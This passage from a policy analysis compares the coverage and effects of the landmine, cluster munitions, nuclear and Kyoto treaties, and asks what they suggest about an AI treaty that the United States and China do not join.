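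The Convention on Cluster Munitions had even lower coverage when measured by stockpile. Forty-two parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, which contained 179 million bomblets. In 2004, the US Defense Department told Congress that it had about 5.5 million cluster munitions containing roughly 728 million bomblets. The parties' share of these two stocks combined was about 20 per cent. Russia and China have not published their totals, and including them would lower the share further.

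| Parties' share | Mine ban | Cluster munitions ban |
|---|---|---|
| Past and present producers | 71% in 2025; 67% after Finland and Poland left | About 47% in 2026 |
| Stocks before parties destroyed theirs | 27–52% | At most 20% |
| Countries and areas with contaminated land | 56% in 2025 | 38% in 2026 |
| Governments that recently used the weapon | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The cluster munitions ban has about as little coverage as an AI treaty would have without the United States and China. This makes it a harder test than the mine ban of the claim that a treaty needs the main holders to join. If that were true of all treaties, we would expect the cluster munitions ban to have achieved almost nothing.

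The Convention on Cluster Munitions has restrained its members well. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a party using, making or transferring cluster munitions since joining. Outside the treaty, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used them in the latest reporting period. Recorded casualties from cluster munitions came to at least 1,063 in 2025, among the worst years so far. Almost 90 per cent of them (927) were in Ukraine, in a war between two states that have not joined the treaty.

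The members' clean record may partly reflect which states joined. A state that expects to need cluster munitions has a good reason to stay out, as Poland and Romania did, and both now show signs of new production. Without the ban, many of the 179 million bomblets destroyed might have stayed in storage until they expired. The number destroyed is therefore an upper limit on how many the ban kept out of use, and the true number could be much lower.

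Thailand's border conflict with Cambodia is some evidence that joining a ban changes what a government does in a war, though one conflict cannot settle the matter. Both countries belong to the mine ban, but Thailand has not joined the cluster munitions ban. In 2025 Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia and accused Cambodia of laying mines, which Cambodia denied. Both governments treated mine-laying as an offence, while Thailand felt free to use cluster munitions because it had never agreed to give them up.

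### Why each new member helped

Landmines usually stay where an army puts them, so most of their victims live nearby. A state that joins the ban must destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its mined land within ten, though many take much longer. Clearing the land benefits the people who live there even if other states don't join. Croatia finished in 2026 after nearly 30 years, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Its farmers can now use that land safely, though the United States, Russia and China never signed the ban.

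These gains also accumulate. The parties cleared and destroyed at least 105,640 antipersonnel mines in 2024, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) gives 115,000 for 2025. Each of those mines could have injured someone. A treaty with half as many members would have achieved perhaps half as much, and one with a few small members would still have benefited the people who lived there.

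Some mines do cross borders. In July 2024, the South Korean military said that monsoon rains had washed away North Korean mines and warned that some could reach the South. A month later, the authorities in Changbai, a Chinese county on the North Korean border, told residents to stay away from the river. But these are exceptions, and a mine that floats downstream threatens only the people along that river.

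Unlike landmines, cluster munitions mostly land on other countries' territory, so a state's restraint often benefits foreigners. The harm is still confined to the area attacked. Many bomblets fail to explode on landing and then act much like mines. In Laos they still kill and injure farmers and children more than 50 years after the bombing stopped. An air force that gives up the weapon leaves no new bomblets behind, even if another keeps using it elsewhere.

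A ban covering a fifth of the world's stock could still be worthwhile because a large state outside it cannot undo what its members have achieved by their own restraint.

### Did the bans change states that stayed out?

Supporters of the bans often claim that the bans also restrained the great powers. The best evidence for this is the trade in mines. At least nine non-parties have formally halted exports at some point, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. From its first report in 1999 until late 2024, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines never conclusively documented one state supplying antipersonnel mines to another. So when the parties stopped selling mines, no large non-party openly took over their customers.

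It is less clear that the treaty caused this restraint. The United States halted exports on 23 October 1992, five years before the treaty was signed in December 1997 and in the same month that six organisations founded the campaign. The campaign says that trade had largely stopped by the mid-1990s, and credits both its own movement and the stigma the treaty created. Given these dates, the treaty at most helped to keep the trade from resuming.

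American policy since then is the most detailed test. President Bill Clinton was an early supporter of a ban, but the United States did not join, arguing that it needed mines in Korea. For two decades, though, it acted much as if it had joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones and gave more money than any other country to clearing mines abroad.

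The campaign removed the United States from its list of producers in 2014, restored it in 2020 when the first Trump administration lifted a ban on production, and removed it again after the Biden administration prohibited production and acquisition in June 2022. The 2022 policy also ruled out exports and, outside the Korean Peninsula, committed the United States not to help anyone do what the mine ban treaty prohibits. That commitment is the clearest sign of the treaty's influence, because a government that had refused to join the treaty was using it as the standard for its own conduct.

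The commitment lasted about two and a half years. On 20 November 2024, five days before a major conference of the treaty's members, the Biden administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, but the administration announced a second transfer on 2 December. It described the transfers as a limited exception.

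Under President Donald Trump, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy in a memo dated 2 December 2025. Abramson reports that the memo removes the geographic limits on using mines and lets senior commanders decide where to deploy those designed to stop working after a time. The mine ban also prohibits mines of this kind. The United States had kept its 3 million mines throughout, so its years of restraint had done little to reduce what it could use.

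Military need, rather than the treaty, could explain most of this history. The United States had little use for mines in the wars it fought after 1997, so it lost almost nothing by giving them up. When Ukraine needed them to slow Russian infantry, the United States abandoned its restraint. The treaty probably influenced the policies of 2014 and 2022, which followed it more closely than military need alone would explain. But both policies were executive decisions that a later administration could reverse, whereas a party to the treaty would at least have had to withdraw first.

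Other large non-parties show less sign of the treaty's influence. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022. Some were POM-3s, a new type that detects footsteps through the ground. Their markings showed that Russia had made them as recently as 2021. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the campaign began reporting. India ordered 700,000 new Nipun mines, and its army reportedly received the first at the end of 2021. A South Korean company is developing an artillery-fired mine for mass production in 2030 or 2031. No new state joined the treaty between the end of 2017 and March 2025.

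States outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions are also showing less restraint over these weapons. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but production has since resumed under a three-year contract with the US Defense Department. Mines Action Canada also cites evidence that North Korea has supplied Russia with cluster munitions and that the United States intends to make its own again. In all, there was evidence of new production in nine countries, including China, India and Russia.

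Both bans therefore seem to have had a weak effect on states that did not join them. The effect was strongest on exports and on armies that had little need for the weapon.

### Why five states left the mine ban

Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions ban, in March 2025. That summer, five states gave notice that they would leave the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left by the end of December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) calls these the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Membership peaked at 166 in 2025 and is now 162, after the five states left and Lebanon joined.

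All five states are on or near Russia's borders. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the region's security had fundamentally deteriorated and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. All five had joined the treaty even though Russia never did, but the threat changed when Russia invaded a neighbour that belonged to the treaty and used mines there on a huge scale.

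The military case for leaving was weaker than the political one. In January 2024, the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that more efficient modern weapons could do the same job. The commander of the Estonian forces told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no current need to leave. Finland's armed forces took a similar view in 2022. These governments left anyway, which suggests that governments are unlikely to keep to a ban on a weapon their generals consider decisive.

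The treaty's exit rules may have encouraged them to leave early. A party must give six months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when that period ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A state that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while still at peace. Finland's prime minister gave roughly this reason in April 2025, when he said that Finland faced no immediate military threat and that leaving would let it prepare for a changing security environment.

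Ukraine waited until it could no longer leave the treaty, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending it until the end of the war. In its draft law, Ukraine cited the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances, arguing that it had joined because it relied on Russia's 1994 promise not to use force against it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replied that the mine ban applies "under any circumstances", including war, and that Ukraine knew this when it joined. In December 2025 the other parties also rejected the suspension, but they had no way to enforce their view.

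States can stay in the treaty despite having a dangerous neighbour outside it. Norway also borders Russia, but it has remained a party and criticised the withdrawals. Lebanon joined in 2026 during an armed conflict. At least 22 parties and the African Group expressed concern about the five departures, and no larger wave of withdrawals has followed. Most members are far from Russia, and Russian mines in Ukraine do not threaten countries such as Brazil or South Africa.

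Distance protects states less from a non-party's AI, which could affect security on every continent. A treaty that left out both leading AI states might therefore put many more of its members in Finland's position.

The five withdrawals removed only 3 per cent of the mine ban's members, but they could reverse a larger share of the stockpile destruction achieved under it. Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to make a million from 2028, according to figures from Norwegian People's Aid in Teknisk Ukeblad. Together, these mines would equal more than a quarter of the stockpiled mines that parties have destroyed since the treaty began. Poland's plan would give it the second-largest known stock in the world, after Russia's.

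## How do the nuclear treaties compare?

The United States and Russia have almost 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, slightly more than the American and Chinese share of AI compute. Washington and Moscow led the negotiation of every treaty that has done much to limit these weapons. The 2017 ban, which other states wrote without them, covers no warheads.

### Having the bomb and being able to build it

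In *World nuclear forces*, written for the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine states had a total of 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Russia had 5,420, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea about 60. Most of these governments disclose little, so Kristensen and Korda base their estimates largely on what is known of each state's missiles, aircraft and submarines, and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably made.

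These figures give an effective number of holders, N, of about 2.7. The squares of the American and Russian shares are 0.171 and 0.198, and the squares of the other seven shares together add only about 0.004. About a fifth of the warheads are retired and awaiting dismantlement. Without them, the two largest holders have 83 per cent of the remainder and N is 2.8.

AI compute is more concentrated than nuclear arsenals by this measure, with an N of 1.8 to 1.9, even though the top two states' combined share is slightly smaller. This is because the United States is far ahead of China in compute, while Russia and the United States have similar arsenals.

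Many more states could build nuclear weapons than have them. No agreed list of these states exists, but the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests provides a rough one. It names 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect. They were chosen because they had nuclear power or research reactors and helped to negotiate the text. Nine of them have nuclear weapons today, and the other 35 all belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Some of the 35, such as Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had only a small research reactor and were far from being able to build a bomb. But Japan, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Sweden are also on the list, and they have the industry and scientists to build one.

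In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The fear was reasonable, since Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil all explored getting nuclear weapons or began work towards them, and later stopped. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main rule prohibits members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. This rule applied to dozens of states that were in a position to try.

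### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty came about

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the eighteen-nation committee in Geneva that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each submitted its own draft in 1965. They disagreed mainly over whether America's allies, above all West Germany, could share control of American weapons. After settling that, they submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967, but left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They added the missing text in January 1968 and presented a joint draft in March. In June the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

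The rules on entry into force also allowed either the United States or the Soviet Union to block the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty alone. The United Kingdom had the same power, because the treaty needed ratification by all three of its depositaries, the governments that keep the official copies, as well as by 40 other states. It took effect on 5 March 1970.

Other states still changed the text considerably. The drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other non-aligned members of the committee objected that this put nearly all the duties on states without the bomb. The superpowers then added Article VI, which requires every party to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race, and Sweden persuaded them to add the words "at an early date". Mexico also got them to add a duty to help other parties with peaceful nuclear technology and an article protecting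 regional nuclear-free zones like the one Latin American states had just created.

America's allies won changes too. Italy opposed a permanent treaty, and the final text set an initial term of 25 years. West Germany and its neighbours won the right to make inspection agreements as a group, which kept a role for Euratom, their own nuclear agency.

The time limit turned out to be valuable to the states without nuclear weapons. When the 25 years ran out in 1995, the parties made the treaty permanent, and in return those states got a promise to complete a nuclear test ban by 1996 and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

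None of these changes limited the superpowers' arsenals. India had wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons as part of the bargain, and it never joined. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature, and the number kept rising for another 18 years. States without nuclear weapons could get better terms for agreeing not to build them, but they could not make the superpowers disarm.

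The treaty also worked without France and China until 1992, although both had nuclear weapons. This counts against the claim that every nuclear state must take part from the start. But in the mid-1980s the two together had less than 1 per cent of the world's warheads, and neither could have made the treaty very effective if the superpowers had stayed out.

It is hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970. Only nine states have them, and of these only North Korea built them after joining the treaty, announcing its withdrawal in 2003. The main rival explanation is American pressure. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons work when the United States threatened to withdraw its support. Under either explanation, a superpower was deeply involved. A group of middle powers could have written the same rules in 1968, but could not have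 offered South Korea military protection in exchange for obeying them.

The superpowers joined the treaty because its rules suited them, and it required very little of them at first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in stopping more states from getting the bomb.

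That imbalance still causes problems for the treaty. Its parties ended their latest review conference on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over wording on a Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying, and the United States had done so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

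Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the 2026 conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". A failed review conference leaves the treaty's duties in force but damages states' willingness to keep honouring them. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's director, Karim Haggag, describes the failure as a blow to the bargain in which nuclear-armed states move towards disarmament and other states forgo nuclear weapons.

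### American and Russian arms control

The two superpowers limited their own arsenals in separate agreements with each other. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stock peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. All but about a thousand were American or Soviet, so N was close to 2, much as it is for AI compute today. By January 2026 the world total had fallen by 83 per cent.

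The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles. START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Strategic weapons are long-range weapons that one country could use against the other's homeland. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments inspected each other's bases and exchanged data on their forces.

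These treaties account for only part of the fall in warhead numbers. They limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but none required either side to destroy the warheads it removed. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev also announced matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and the end of the Cold War gave both governments less reason to keep large arsenals. Whatever the cause, two states made nearly all the reductions. If every other nuclear power had disarmed in 1986, the world total of warheads would have fallen by less than 2 per cent.

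Arms control of this kind lasts only as long as the two governments want it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. SIPRI's yearbook summary (2026) concludes that the framework for strategic arms control "has collapsed". Kristensen and Korda note that the treaty's end also removed the official data on American and Russian deployments, so outside estimates are now less certain. The number of usable warheads worldwide rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745, although part of the increase comes from a reassessment of Russia's forces. Russia and the United States are both likely to deploy more warheads, according to SIPRI.

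China's growing arsenal has made a new treaty between the United States and Russia harder to reach. Americans who want a larger arsenal cite China's deployments as a reason to put more warheads on existing missiles. China has declined to negotiate limits alongside the other two, yet even with 1,000 warheads in 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has in its usable stockpile now. Two states can find it hard to limit themselves when a third is catching up, even if the third is still far behind.

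An earlier failure shows that concentration alone does not produce agreement. In 1946 the United States had every nuclear weapon, an N of 1. Its Baruch Plan would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz reports Boudreaux's explanation that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The successful treaties came later, when the Soviet Union had its own arsenal to bargain with.

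### The ban that the nuclear powers did not join

Many states without nuclear weapons grew tired of waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm. Between 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, and campaigners against mines and cluster munitions applied the methods they had used in those campaigns. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons.

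On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The vote against came from the Netherlands, the only NATO member that attended.

The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. Under Article 1, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces, members may never develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. They also may not threaten to use them, help anyone do what the treaty prohibits, or let another state station its weapons on their territory.

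By November 2026, 101 of the world's 197 states had signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*. Not all of these states are bound by it. When the total was 100, The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty* listed 75 full parties and 25 states that had only signed.

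| Treaty | Nuclear-armed parties | Parties' share of all warheads, January 2026 | Limit on the parties' own warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China | 96% | None, only a duty to negotiate |
| New START (expired February 2026) | United States, Russia | 86% | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each |
| 2017 nuclear ban | None | 0% | Complete ban, but no party has any |

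The ban also changed little for its own members, all of which had already agreed not to have nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The mine ban, by contrast, required France, Germany and Italy to destroy mines. The newest duties in the nuclear ban are to refuse to host other states' weapons and to help people harmed by nuclear tests. The duty to help could matter a good deal in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested hundreds of weapons, and in Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs.

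The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed to set up an international mechanism to assist victims (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). They postponed a decision on a trust fund to pay for it. The declaration rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and urges all other states to join the treaty (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026).

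The contrast with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's conference in May is partly due to who attended. None of the states at this meeting had nuclear weapons, which made it easier to agree that deterrence is a fallacy. The declaration passed by consensus, but no government that could carry out its main demand had a vote.

### Has the ban influenced states outside it?

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty never expected the nuclear powers to sign at once. They expect the stigma of a ban to gradually influence banks, allied governments and public opinion in the nuclear-armed states. In The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*, Melissa Parke, who directs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, describes the states that rely on nuclear weapons as a shrinking minority with no right to endanger everyone else.

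Financial data give this view some support. In 2021, the campaign and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counted 338 financial institutions that invested in or lent to companies that make nuclear weapons. By early 2025 the count had fallen by 23 per cent, to 260. However, the total these institutions had invested or lent rose over the same period. The companies could evidently still raise money, and since Russia's invasion of Ukraine several European investors have relaxed their limits on arms makers.

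The treaty may also have affected what governments say about nuclear threats. Its members condemned all such threats at their first meeting, in June 2022. Five months later the leaders of the G20, a group that includes the United States, China, India and Russia, declared that the use or threat of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Campaigners see a connection, but Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine all year, and China and India had their own reasons to object.

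The United States tried to stop the nuclear ban, which suggests that it took the treaty seriously and thought it could have some influence. In October 2020, shortly before the treaty had enough ratifications to take effect, the Trump administration wrote to states that had joined and urged them to withdraw, but none did.

Military policy has nevertheless moved away from disarmament since the ban took effect. Two months later, in March 2021, the British government raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. In 2025 it announced that it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, restoring a role that the Royal Air Force gave up in 1998. President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. Kristensen and Korda report that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to strengthen their arsenals in 2025.

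America's allies have also become less interested in the treaty. Germany, Norway and Belgium sent observers to the members' meetings in 2022 and 2023, but no NATO state attended the next one, in March 2025. Polish officials have said they would like to host American nuclear weapons, and Finland and Sweden have suggested they might accept them in wartime. Sweden is a particularly clear loss for the campaign because it voted for the ban in 2017, then decided against joining and later entered NATO.

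Russia's war in Ukraine probably explains most of this, and the world might have rearmed slightly faster without the ban. But no nuclear-armed state is known to have given up a warhead because of the ban.

Critics make a stronger charge, summarised by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, that the ban is divisive and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In theory, a state could leave the older treaty and its inspections while claiming that its membership of the new one proved its good faith. The evidence for this harm is weak. The ban's members have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that treaty's last three review conferences failed over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran.

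The United States, Britain and France object instead that the treaty is incompatible with the deterrence on which they and their allies rely. They said on the day it was adopted that they would never join it. Their consistent opposition also makes it very unlikely that the ban will become customary law that binds them.

The ban may have more value as preparation. Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state that joins must immediately take its weapons off operational status and then destroy them under an agreed plan. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for the destruction. If a future government in one of the nine states wanted to disarm, a legal procedure would already exist. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié's proposal that Canada prepare an AI treaty for use after a crisis relies on the same idea. No state has used Article 4 yet, so there is no evidence of how well a treaty written without the main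 holders would suit them when they needed it.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

An AI treaty without the United States and China would restrain its members somewhat more than the nuclear ban does. The ban's members have no warheads, whereas states other than the two AI leaders have about 18 per cent of AI compute. The ban's members had also already promised to forgo nuclear weapons. No such promise exists for frontier AI, so a treaty could impose new limits on French or South Korean developers, which the nuclear ban never did for Austria or Mexico.

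Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from wartime secrecy to the liability of power companies. Many of the writers stress how different the two technologies are. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Several of the differences concern how widely each technology is spread.

Governments own all nuclear warheads, but private companies do most frontier AI work. A president who signs an arms treaty can order the army to carry it out. To carry out an AI treaty, the American government would have to regulate companies that have lawyers, investors and political allies. Those companies also have staff and customers in many countries, which gives other governments some influence over them, whereas Mexico never had comparable influence over the American nuclear arsenal.

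Civilian use creates a larger difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let states keep nuclear power if they gave up the bomb. This was workable partly because inspectors can tell the two uses apart by measuring uranium enrichment. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. The same AI model, however, can help a company write software and an army plan an attack, so a state that gave up frontier models would also lose much of their civilian value. One response, which Hatz attributes to Emery-Xu and colleagues, is a version of the treaty in which a limited group of states develops advanced AI and shares the benefits. The other states would have to trust the developers to keep sharing.

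AI models can also spread in a way that warheads cannot, because anyone with an open-weight model, or a stolen copy of any other, can make more copies. Two states could therefore do nearly all the development while dozens had the resulting models. Sastry and colleagues, cited by Hatz, favour controlling chips roughly as nuclear treaties control uranium, but acknowledge that releasing trained models has no close nuclear parallel. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Baker is more optimistic about inspection, and argues that work on hardware could make it no harder than problems arms inspectors have already handled.

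These differences affect what an AI treaty could enforce more than who would need to join it. The nuclear record strongly supports the argument that a treaty will do little to restrain a concentrated activity if the main holders don't join. It also shows that a concentrated activity can be regulated, since two rivals with nearly all the world's warheads agreed to limits and inspected each other for decades. Whether the United States and China could do the same for AI depends on their interests as well as their shares of frontier AI.

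The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less suitable model for AI than its popularity suggests. It stopped dozens of capable states from acquiring nuclear weapons but did not limit the largest arsenals. A similar AI treaty would prevent South Korea, France or Japan from catching up while allowing the laboratories in California and Hangzhou to continue their work. If the main danger is what the most advanced developers build next, START is the closer precedent, because it limited the two leading nuclear powers and needed only their signatures.

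## How do the climate and ozone treaties compare?

The United States and China together emit about 41 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, which is half their combined share of AI compute. A climate treaty could therefore cover most emissions without either of them. The Kyoto Protocol covered far less than that, because it took effect without the United States and set no limit for China, and world emissions kept rising. The 1987 ozone treaty had American support from the start and almost ended the use of the chemicals it regulated.

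### Who emits

China produced 29.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 and the United States 11.1 per cent, according to Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026), a report on the European Commission's EDGAR emissions database. India produced 8.3 per cent, the European Union 5.8, Russia 4.8, Indonesia 2.5 and Japan 2.

These shares give an effective number of holders, N, of between 8 and 9, compared with just under 2 for AI compute by location. The squares of the Chinese and American shares are 0.087 and 0.012, and the squares of the other five shares add 0.014. No remaining country has more than Indonesia's 2.5 per cent, so the rest together add at most 0.009.

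Emissions were spread even more widely when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol. The country tables in EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025) give an N of about 12 for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 1990, and about 7 in 2024. Over that period, the United States' share of these emissions fell from 22 to 12 per cent, while China's rose from 11 to 33 per cent.

### Kyoto's 55 per cent rule

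The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that left developing countries without limits, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, partly because China and India had no targets.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect without the United States, but only narrowly. Article 25, reproduced by the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, required at least 55 states to ratify, including industrialised states with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories* records Iceland as the 55th state to ratify, which met the first condition, but the emissions condition was harder to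 meet.

The UNFCCC secretariat's edition of the *Kyoto Protocol* includes the official table of 1990 emissions for this calculation. The United States had 36.1 per cent of the industrialised countries' total, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Australia 2.1.

| Industrialised states staying out | Calculation | Share remaining | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 − 36.1 | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Russia | 63.9 − 17.4 | 46.5% | No |
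| United States and Japan | 63.9 − 8.5 | 55.4% | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 55.4 − 2.1 | 53.3% | No |

Once the United States had left, Russia alone could keep the Kyoto Protocol from taking effect. Japan could too after Australia also refused to ratify, but Japan ratified in 2002. Whether the protocol took effect then depended on Russia, which ratified in November 2004. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

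The rule gave Russia a strong bargaining position over a treaty that required almost nothing of it. Russia's target was to emit no more than in 1990, and its fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell by 31 per cent between 1990 and 2000 as Soviet industry collapsed, so it would have spare emission allowances to sell. In May 2004 the European Union also agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would move faster towards ratifying Kyoto.

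### What Kyoto achieved

When the Kyoto Protocol took effect, it had 128 parties, but only 30 industrialised countries had binding targets, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005*. According to EDGAR, the countries with targets produced about 28 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2005, or 29 per cent including Australia, which ratified in 2007. The United States and China, which had no binding limits, together produced 40 per cent.

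Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen examined the Kyoto Protocol's final accounts in 2016 and found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied. Nine had emitted more than their targets and made up the difference with credits, mostly bought abroad. As a group, the 36 emitted an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined target. However, about 2.2 billion tonnes of that came from targets set far above what Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries were likely to emit.

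Compliance is therefore weak evidence that the Kyoto Protocol changed anything, and studies of its effect disagree. Nada Maamoun (2019) compared the emissions of countries that had targets with a statistical estimate of what they would have emitted without the treaty, and concluded that Kyoto had lowered their emissions by about 7 per cent. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) used a similar method on a smaller group of countries and found very little effect. The American record is another reason for caution about crediting the treaty. The United States, which was outside Kyoto, cut its fossil carbon dioxide emissions by 13 per cent between 2005 and 2015, largely because cheap gas replaced coal. The 27 current members of the European Union cut theirs by 16 per cent over the same period.

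Even Maamoun's figure implies a small effect on world emissions. A 7 per cent cut by countries with 28 per cent of emissions comes to about 2 per cent of the total, or 0.6 billion tonnes a year. Between 2005 and 2015, China's emissions grew by that much about every sixteen months. World emissions of fossil carbon dioxide rose from 22.7 billion tonnes in 1990 to 36.3 billion in 2015, and China accounted for 61 per cent of the increase.

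The coalition then shrank when Canada withdrew in 2012. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2005 its fossil carbon dioxide emissions were 32 per cent above that level. The penalty for missing a target was a stricter limit in the next period, which a country could avoid by leaving. Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, had said that the protocol could not work because it did not cover the United States and China.

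According to the Wikipedia article *Kyoto Protocol*, Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the treaty but took no emissions targets for its second period, from 2013 to 2020. The 37 countries that took targets accounted for only about 12 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2015. The amendment that set those targets took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

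Kyoto's members limited their emissions while the United States and China did not. This did little harm to their security, but they paid higher costs than their competitors, which was enough to drive several of them away. Governments that saw frontier AI as a military matter would have more reason to leave a similar AI treaty.

### Did emissions move to other countries?

Limiting one country's emissions can raise another's. A German steelmaker that pays a carbon price may lose business to a Chinese one that doesn't. If parties to a treaty burn less coal and oil, world fuel prices may also fall, and non-parties may burn more. This shift of a restricted activity from parties to non-parties is called displacement, or carbon leakage in climate research.

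The most worrying evidence comes from Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr. They estimated in 2012 that Kyoto targets had reduced countries' domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but had not changed their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods. That would mean emissions displaced abroad cancelled the whole domestic reduction. Their 2015 study of trade between pairs of countries found a smaller change, with imports from countries without targets containing about 8 per cent more carbon because of the treaty.

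China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, around the time most members of the Kyoto Protocol were ratifying it. China's exports to Europe and Japan would have grown quickly even without Kyoto, so the effects of the two treaties are hard to separate. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) studied the European Union's carbon market and found no evidence that it had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. But carbon prices were low in the years they studied, and the most exposed factories received most of their permits free, so a strict limit might have moved more factories abroad.

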